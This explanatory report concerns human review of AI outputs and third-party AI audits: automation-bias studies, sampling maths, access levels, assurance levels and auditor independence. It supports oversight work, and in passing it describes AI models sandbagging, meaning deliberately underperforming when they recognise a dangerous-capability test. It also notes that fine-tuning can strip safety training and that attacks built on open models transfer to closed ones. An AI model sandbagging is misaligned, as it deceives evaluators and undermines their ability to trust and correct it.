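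Red lines attach consequences to the tests, but they don't necessarily give the specialists any power. In 2024 there was no common standard for acceptable risk, so each developer set its own thresholds, which it could also change. Alaga and colleagues therefore propose grading frameworks partly on "empowerment", meaning whether the people who implement them have the power to do so. Outside researchers could grade the frameworks in surveys, which gives a high degree of independence, or a third party could grade them in an audit with access to confidential information. The graders would have to rely on judgement in both cases, because many of the criteria are hard to measure.

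### How well experts catch AI errors

In the last form of expert control, a professional reviews individual outputs. The reviewer may have to approve each output before anyone uses it (*human in the loop*), or may watch the system at work and intervene when necessary (*human on the loop*). Both arrangements depend on the reviewer noticing errors, and recent studies give good reason to worry that reviewers will miss them.

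*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

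That comparison probably overstates over-reliance, because the other group had correct advice, which may account for part of the gap. But wrong advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its baseline.

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to everyday review. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, according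 to Medical Economics. Yet 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The sample was small and the patients were fictitious, but a reviewer who catches only a quarter to a third of errors is a weak safeguard.

Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents, also found that more training protected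 against over-reliance, but the sample was too small to show by how much.

Other reviewers have done much better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of a language model's responses. They usually caught the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 per cent excludes any fabrications they overlooked, but the lower error rate is encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, cites a study in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

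Reviewers probably do better when they can easily check the output against something they know. A clinician editing a consultation note usually attended the consultation, but a physician reading a draft reply has to open the patient's record and work out the answer again, which removes much of the benefit of having a draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which supports this explanation. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page.

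Warning experts that AI advice may be wrong can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The method will fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the light will then be green. Asking the AI to explain its advice is less promising, since explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

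### How many errors a sample leaves in use

Reviewing every output is expensive, so organisations often review a sample. Suppose 50 of a system's 10,000 outputs contain a serious error. A random 10 per cent sample will include about five of them. A reviewer who spots 80 per cent of the errors in the sample will find about four, and about 46 faulty outputs will stay in use.

The sample is still useful for estimating the error rate. Four errors in 1,000 outputs is 0.4 per cent, and dividing by the reviewer's 80 per cent detection rate gives 0.5 per cent, which is the true rate. But real samples vary. The reviewer would find two errors or fewer in about one in five samples, which suggests a rate of 0.25 per cent at most, and six or more in another one in five. The organisation also needs to know the detection rate, which it can measure by adding known errors to the reviewer's queue and removing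 them before anyone uses the outputs.

| Outputs checked | Errors each reviewer spots | Errors found | Errors left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random sample | 80% | 4 | 46 |
| All, one reviewer | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| All, one reviewer | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| All, two reviewers who miss errors independently | 80% | 48 | 2 |

The 30 per cent is roughly the share of errors that physicians caught in the study by Biro and colleagues. It may be optimistic for a real queue. In the studies with planted errors, between 22 and 50 per cent of the relevant outputs were wrong, but here only one in 200 is, and a reviewer who has just approved 199 good outputs may not read the next one closely.

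A sample prevents more harm when the errors have a common cause. If all four errors come from scanned forms that the system misread, the team can search the other 9,000 outputs for those based on scanned forms and correct any with the same error. If the errors are unrelated, the organisation can use the sample only to estimate how many people the system is harming.

Every output needs a check, then, when a single error could do serious harm that nobody can reverse, and nobody else is likely to catch it first. For smaller harms, the decision is about cost. Checking an output is worthwhile if

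*pdH* > *c*

where *p* is the share of outputs with a serious error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer spots it, *H* is the harm it would do and *c* is the cost of the check. Clinicians in one simulation cited in *For the record* needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, checking all 10,000 outputs takes 750 hours and checking the sample takes 75. If each check costs $6, full review pays for itself once a serious error does more than $1,500 of harm. With a reviewer who spots only 30 per cent of errors, the figure is $4,000. A wrong answer from the document-search tool will rarely cost that much, while a wrong triage decision easily could.

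Careful review can use up the time that developers often promise AI will save reviewers. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work. If a hospital can't check every output that needs it, it should use the system for fewer tasks. It could also direct reviewers to the riskiest outputs, provided they also check a small random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors remain there.

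Full review may not be enough either. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors will miss 35 of the 50, and the reviewer's signature will make those errors look safe. If that number is unacceptable, the organisation should not rely on human review to justify releasing the system.

### Where an expert control is enough

Expert controls work well for narrow technical questions with a definite answer, such as whether the loan model still predicts default. They also suit fields with very few experts, and systems that change quickly, because a specialist who already knows the model can retest a new version in days. Ellul and colleagues describe a similar approach in Malta, where the technology regulator made its own audits voluntary for most AI systems but let other authorities require them for critical uses, as the health authority did for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

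An expert control isn't enough to support a claim to the public because, for example, an applicant refused a loan has no more reason to trust the lender's validators than to trust its internal auditors. Publishing the review helps, as under Canada's peer-review rule, but readers still need to know who chose the reviewer and what the reviewer was allowed to see.

Experts also have no special authority over disputed values. A statistician can calculate that a lower cut-off would give loans to 300 more creditworthy applicants and cause 40 more defaults. But the lender's board, and perhaps the people the lender serves, should decide within the law whether to accept that trade-off. A report that presents one cut-off as technically correct hides the value judgement behind it.

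Finally, experts may depend on the developer for their salary, their next contract or their access to the model. SR 11-7 describes a related bias, in which business staff who use models are less likely to question results that benefit them. Experts who depend on the developer may still do excellent work, but when they report finding no problems, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the report is honest.

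One complaint about expert controls is that managers ignore the experts. The usual reply is that a company can give its experts a veto over releases and direct access to the board, and this answers the complaint well. With a veto, the head of credit has to persuade the validator and can't just overrule them. Direct access means the board hears about the disagreement before the launch. A company that relies on expert controls for anything dangerous should grant both.

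But a veto does little to make experts independent. An expert who expects to lose the next contract after blocking a launch may never use the veto, and the public can't tell whether an unused veto means that every model was sound. The board can look for the evidence that SR 11-7 recommended, a record of models that changed or never went into use because an expert objected. It should also protect the experts' pay and require managers to give written reasons for overruling them. Even with these protections, experts who can block a release share responsibility for the releases they allow, so somebody else has to judge whether the control works. In banks, that is generally the job of internal audit, which under SR 26-2 examines whether validation is rigorous instead of repeating it.

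## Carrying out a third-party audit

A third-party auditor can give outsiders assurance that a company's own auditors and specialists can't. But the auditor has usually never seen the system before, and the company controls most of the evidence. The two sides therefore have to agree on a good deal before testing starts, and a careless agreement can spoil even a competently conducted audit.

Suppose the lender wants to announce that its loan-scoring model treats men and women alike, and hires an outside firm to check.

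### Turning a promise into criteria

The claim that a lender "treats men and women alike" is too vague to audit. It could mean that the lender approves the same share of men and women, or that men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan. These two meanings can conflict. If 80 per cent of female applicants and 60 per cent of male applicants would repay, a model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. Men and women who would repay would then have the same chance of a loan, but the men's approval rate would be 0.75 times the women's, below the usual threshold of 0.8.

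The auditor and the lender should write down which meaning of fairness they will test, on what data and with what pass mark, before either has seen a result. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called *pre-registration*, because it stops people from choosing a test to get the result they want. Suppose an unfair model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the lender can pick from ten independent tests after seeing the results, the chance that the model has passed at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

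Pre-registration shouldn't limit the auditor to the company's preferred methods. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to widen the audit if they find something unexpected. An auditor who notices that the model gives lower scores to part-time workers, most of whom are women, should investigate and state in the report that the test was added after pre-registration.

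### Drawing the boundary

The next step is to list what the audit covers, such as the model version, the cut-off, the data, the surrounding software and the staff who can overrule a score. A narrow scope makes the audit cheaper but can lead to an *abstraction error*, Brundage and colleagues' term for a finding that is correct about the part examined but misleading about the organisation as a whole. They were writing about frontier AI developers, but all four kinds of abstraction error they describe can also occur at a lender.

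*Portfolio blindness* occurs when readers assume that the most visible or best-behaved system represents the rest. A lender's main model may be fair while an older model that still decides on car loans is unfair. A frontier developer may tightly control its public chatbot while its staff use an internal tool with much broader permissions.

*Configuration drift* occurs when a system's settings change after the audit but the model stays the same. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women at the audited cut-off, a ratio of 0.9. If the lender then raises the cut-off, the approval rates might fall to 30 and 21 per cent, a ratio of 0.7. A chatbot's developer can cause the same problem by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter.

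Safety can also be *non-compositional*, meaning that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. Suppose applicants must pass the scoring model and then an automated check of their documents. If women pass each stage at 0.85 times the men's rate, each stage looks acceptable when tested alone, but the ratio over both stages is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is not acceptable. Similarly, a language model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when software lets it use tools over a long series of steps. Testing a part alone can also make a system look less safe than it is, because strong controls can keep a risky model fairly safe.

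The last kind is a *boundary mismatch* in security, where the auditor tests the defences around the product but not those around more valuable assets behind it. The lender's website may withstand every attack while any contractor can copy the applicants' records. At a frontier developer, someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of frontier developers should judge the company as a whole, including its systems, computing hardware and governance. An audit that broad would be excessive for a lender with one important model. The lender can avoid most of the errors of a narrower audit by listing every system that affects its lending decisions and having the auditor report which ones the audit left out.

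### What each degree of access can establish

The auditor and the company then agree on what the auditor may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-, grey- and white-box access to the system from "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and uses it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
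|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's queries | That it fails on certain inputs, and how often it fails on a given set |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible output | How likely a rare output is, even if it never appears in testing |
| White-box | All internals, and the ability to train the model further | How it behaves under the strongest known attacks, what abilities it hides, and sometimes why it fails |
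| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | What the developer knew, and whether its decisions were reasonable |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out. A system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And a black-box auditor can't tell whether a chatbot's refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if a later version drops the filter.

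Even a little more access can help an auditor a great deal. An auditor who can only question a model repeatedly can easily miss a rare dangerous answer, as in the tests for dangerous capabilities. With grey-box access, the auditor can calculate the probability of such an answer directly, but only for answers they think to check.

White-box access allows two more kinds of test. The auditor can use the model's internals to search systematically for inputs that make it fail, which usually works better than guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by designing them on open models, then trying them on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. In several studies, training on a small number of examples undid most of a model's safety training.

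Casper and colleagues also hope that auditors will use a model's internals to show that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If an auditor can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. This would be better evidence than a list of harmless conversations. But the auditor may have looked in the wrong way, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

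Cen and Alur put more trust in black-box tests. They point out that developers can produce very different models from the same training data, training procedure or architecture. An auditor can learn how the finished model behaves by querying it, but not from those materials alone. A black-box test also works on any type of model, so the auditor can repeat it unchanged when the developer switches to a new design.

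The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum and accept that some audits need more. To show why, they cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. This amplified emotional content, and posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone reading the ranking formula might have questioned the weighting years before a whistleblower revealed it in 2021.

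The access an auditor needs depends mostly on the claim being audited. An auditor can check a claim about a lender's approval rates using just the lender's decisions and its applicants' characteristics. Black-box tests are weak evidence that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, so an auditor checking that claim should have white-box access or report much less confidence.

The labels are a poor guide to what an auditor saw because papers define them differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but not to the model's internals. If the lender had bought its model from a vendor, an auditor with all the lender's logs would have grey-box access by that definition but only black-box access by Casper and colleagues' definition. The audit report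 should therefore list what the auditor could see and do.

An audit report should also state how long the auditor had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time and background information as separate from access to the model, because an auditor can have plenty of one and very little of another. It reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an auditor can run prepared tests but can hardly design new ones, fix any flaws in them and rerun them.

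### The security objection

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders deep access. An auditor could leak the weights, or lose a password that lets someone else steal them. Even grey-box access can reveal secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

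*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts and was produced with Google's support. It sorts the dangers of giving third parties access into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the audit. The last is easy to overlook but simple to prevent, because accounts can be set to expire automatically.

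One answer is *tiered access*, in which the company grants deeper access only when the risk justifies it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with basic information may suit a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information may suit a large jump in capability. They would reserve white-box access for a step change, or for cases where the decision to release the model depends on the audit's result. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge the size of the jump before the audit. If the developer decides alone, it can limit auditors' access by calling a major release a minor update.

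The developer can also let auditors use the model's internals without being able to copy them, which Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*. The auditor sends a test to the developer's servers through a restricted interface and gets back only the result. In one version, the auditor first develops the tests on a mock model and mock data. A good interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to a request, and a neutral person should settle the dispute quickly so that the developer can't use objections to delay the audit.

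Companies can also let outside auditors examine the material on site, in a clean room like the one proposed for internal evaluators, and take away only approved notes. The lender, for example, could let the auditors analyse applicants' records there and take out only totals. Companies planning a merger use a related arrangement, the *clean team*, whose members see a rival's confidential figures but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

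The company must not watch the auditors work in the room, because it could then prepare the model for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want environments that protect both sides. The software organisation OpenMined has tested one with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, using chips that keep each party's data hidden from the other. The test covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

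Contracts can reduce some of the remaining risk by requiring confidentiality and penalizing leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because developers regularly recruit from one another. Security is therefore a weak reason to refuse auditors access, though a good reason to control it. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. The lender's auditor would then report that it could not confirm the claim of equal treatment because the company refused access.

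### Testing

Before testing anything, the auditor has to confirm that the system under audit is the one customers use. The lender could hand over a deliberately altered copy, or the wrong version by mistake. The auditor can pick some recent applications from the lender's records, run them through the audited model and compare the scores with the recorded ones.

The auditor should keep the test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at the questions, keep them or train on them without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text, known as *canaries*, among the questions. If a later model can complete those strings, its training data probably included the test.

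The company's own test results can save time, but the auditor should reproduce a sample of them from the raw data. Safeguards need testing by people trying to break them. Some language models may do badly on purpose when they recognise a test of dangerous abilities. This is called *sandbagging*, and it is hard to detect with only black-box access.

The lender's auditor also needs a large enough sample of applications. Suppose that in a random sample of 400 women and 400 men, the lender approved 180 women (45 per cent) and 200 men (50 per cent). The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.8. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.04, so the true ratio could be below the pass mark. With 1,600 of each and the same approval rates, the interval narrows to between 0.84 and 0.97, and the auditor can conclude that the lender passes.

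With the smaller sample, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which stands until someone disproves it. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, 800 applications give no reason to doubt it, but they are not enough if the lender has to show that it complies. When an audit is meant to support a company's public promise, the company should have the burden of proof, and the contract should specify this before the auditor draws the sample.

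### Interviews

Tests reveal little about how staff use the model, so the auditor also has to talk to people. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) provides an interview protocol with questions for an organisation's leaders, for the designers, developers and deployers of the system, for its users, and for the communities it affects. Leaders, for example, have to explain what would cause them to shut the system down, and the auditor learns something useful if they have never thought about it.

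Auditors learn more by asking people at different levels about the same practice. The head of credit may say that loan officers review every borderline refusal, while the officers say they have time for about one in five. The auditor can use the log of overruled scores to settle which account is right. Without the log, the report should present both accounts and not favor the one from the more senior person.

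Auditors should also try to reach people who have left the project. In both cases that Kim and colleagues studied, the team had changed over time, and later members couldn't fully explain earlier decisions. In one case, three successive teams had worked on the system.

### Corrections, publication and expiry

The company should see a draft before publication, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose the draft states that the lender never retested the model after raising the cut-off. If the lender produces a dated test report, the auditor should correct the draft. If the lender only wants a rating changed from "serious" to "moderate", it is disputing a judgement, so the auditor should keep the rating and publish the lender's response next to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping a record of all such comments and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration without delaying the rest of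 the audit.

The final report should set out its scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and recommendations. It should contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Without that confirmation, a company could quote only the favourable findings. The contract should also commit the company to publication before the audit's result is known, because otherwise the public will mostly see favourable audits. Separate safeguards are needed for how the auditor is selected and paid.

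Because findings about AI systems become outdated, the report should list the events that would make it invalid. For the lender, these might be a retrained model, a different cut-off, a new source of data, or a monthly approval ratio below 0.8. When one of these occurs, the lender should mark the published summary as expired until the auditor has reviewed the change.

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit. Until there is, a rough numerical trigger is better than the phrase "material change", which a company can interpret as it likes.

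### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report also need to know what kinds of error or deception the auditor could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level and duration | Access | Main methods | What it should detect | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with output probabilities and the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; review of documents; some interviews | Faults that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Well-hidden capabilities; differences between paper and practice; any deliberate concealment |
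| AAL-2, months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; decision records, samples of training logs, and staff | Repeating some internal tests; longer attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models; any record, process or employee | Continuous monitoring; tracking the use of computing power; following major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
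| AAL-4, continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs | Unannounced inspections; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

At the two lower levels, the auditor can find mistakes but mostly has to assume the company isn't lying. To drop that assumption, the auditor must be confident that nothing important is missing from the records, which is much harder than checking the records that exist. One method is to account for the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs cover 95 per cent of them, the other 3.6 million are enough to run 5,000 chips all month. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on how dangerous a model someone could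 train with 5,000 chips.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an independent evaluator, among the first audits at that level. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on large investments. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

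The levels are a proposal, and many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing. Even so, the columns on what an audit can miss are more informative than the usual distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. One weakness is that each level combines duration, access and methods, which don't always go together. For example, an auditor with white-box access for one week fits none of the levels. The audit report should then describe each element separately and not claim the highest level that any one element would justify.

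A high AAL doesn't mean the company did well. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, and readers would have more reason to believe that conclusion than if the audit had been done at AAL-1.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

The AALs indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, but they don't specify what an auditor should ask. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a framework intended to do so for AI systems in general. They call the process "assurance" because they want it to be constructive and to cover how an organisation built the system as well as how the system performs. The process fits this report's definition of an audit, but by "third party" they mean anyone outside the team responsible for the system, which would include a company's internal auditors.

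The framework has four parts. A *responsibility matrix* lists six groups of people against the stages of a system's life, from the original idea to monitoring in use. Kim and colleagues left the cells empty because responsibilities differ between projects, so the auditor has to fill them in. The *interview protocol* has questions for each of the six groups at the stages where that group matters most.

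The auditor grades the answers and the supporting evidence with a *maturity matrix*, which covers 41 topics, such as data collection or the plan for responding to harm. Each topic gets one grade for the process and one for the outcome, and each grade is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, a team that never considered how people do the task today is "lagging" on the process for organisational feasibility. Finally, the auditor uses a *report template* to turn the grades into one of four overall ratings. The lowest means the auditor had too little access to judge, and the others range from below baseline expectations to best practice.

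A single "lagging" among the 82 grades puts the system's overall rating below baseline. If an organisation has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding that grade each time, and the grades are independent, its chance of avoiding it on all 82 is 0.98^82, or about 19 per cent. This rule stops a company from hiding a serious failure behind a good average, but it also means that poor paperwork can put a system below baseline just as easily as having no plan to switch it off. Readers should therefore look at the individual grades, which the template includes.

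Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four of the firm's employees. The tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the interviews suggested that managers had pushed for it to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible.

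The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three users. One of the users wanted concrete information on the system's effects but had no way to get it. Some people without a technical background struggled with the questions. One also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. This is a serious problem because the method is supposed to include those people.

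Six experts in auditing or governance also commented on the framework after a short presentation. Most found it comprehensive and expected experienced auditors to learn it easily. But one thought it was too high-level, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers collected no data, test results or documentation from either system, so they tried out the interviews but hardly tested the method for judging outcomes. Under the framework's rules, both systems would probably have received the lowest rating because the researchers' access was inadequate. The document-tagging case is particularly weak support, because the researchers used its interviews to design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same system. They knew some of the experts professionally and found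 the rest through contacts. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the work.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their results exploratory. They want longer studies that compare teams using the framework with teams that keep their existing practice. A quicker test would be to plant known faults in a system and have two groups of auditors look for them, one with the framework and one without. Until someone does this, auditors can reasonably use the questions and the matrix as checklists, but they shouldn't present the overall rating as evidence that a system is safe.

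## Keeping a paid auditor independent

A thorough audit method is little use if the auditor has a reason to grade generously. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can drop one who reports too many faults, so lenient auditors tend to win repeat business. People who rely on the report can't see the leniency, because a generous report on a bad system looks much like an honest report on a good one. The problem is widespread in AI, where the organization being audited pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander.

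Audits can become more lenient without bribery if clients switch firms after negative reports. Suppose two firms each audit 50 lenders of similar quality. Each year, the strict firm gives negative reports to 30 per cent of its clients and the lenient firm to 10 per cent, and half of the lenders with negative reports switch to the other firm. The strict firm will shrink until it has 25 of the 100 lenders. The two firms will then issue a total of 15 negative reports a year, down from 20, even though no lender has improved.

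Emissions tests for cars, a simple form of product certification, have failed in this way. Raji and colleagues review studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones and avoided stations that had failed their cars. Stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services were also more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the emissions standard. These inspectors had a legal limit and an instrument to measure emissions, so clear criteria alone don't remove the conflict of interest.

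### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

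Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
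- They paid auditors from a central fund instead of letting the plants pay. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a modest profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

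The old system was largely corrupt. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while backchecks showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of backcheck readings fell in that range. A reading just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

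The new system cut these false readings by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. Some auditors still cheated under the new system. Auditors reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the particle limit, while backchecks found 14 per cent in that range.

About six months after the last audit, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the project, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an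 honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better audits. If backchecks were the only change, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover a proper audit.

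Gujarat adopted a version of the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. The scheme also sets the fee in advance and has academic auditors do rechecks, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of development programme evaluations. The plants still pay the fee, which suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether the payer can choose the auditor or bargain over the price.

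### What carries over to AI

Some AI audits are easier to recheck than measurements of a chimney's emissions, because an archived model and dataset don't change from day to day as pollution does. If the lender's auditor reports that women's approval rate is 0.9 times men's, a second examiner can recalculate the ratio from the same records and should get exactly the same answer. Regulators could therefore try the Gujarat package on hiring filters and loan models fairly soon.

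Many AI audits, though, end in a judgement, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, rather than a physical reading that can be repeated. An accuracy bonus would reward auditors for agreeing with the second examiner, so an auditor who found an unusual fault might leave it out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat the audit, and that an oversight body could measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Repeating audits would expose careless work, but two auditors can also agree because they both missed the same problem.

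Planting faults would let whoever checks the auditor know in advance what the auditor should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the company's cooperation, an oversight body could remove a required approval from the files, or give the auditor a model altered to treat women worse. An auditor who missed such faults would have to explain why. An auditor who found them all might still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

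AI auditors also do fewer audits, which makes rechecks a weaker deterrent. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. For an auditor who falsifies three, the chance is only 49 per cent, and raising it to 89 per cent would mean rechecking more than half of all audits. Repeating a few randomly chosen tests from every audit would probably be cheaper than repeating some audits in full.

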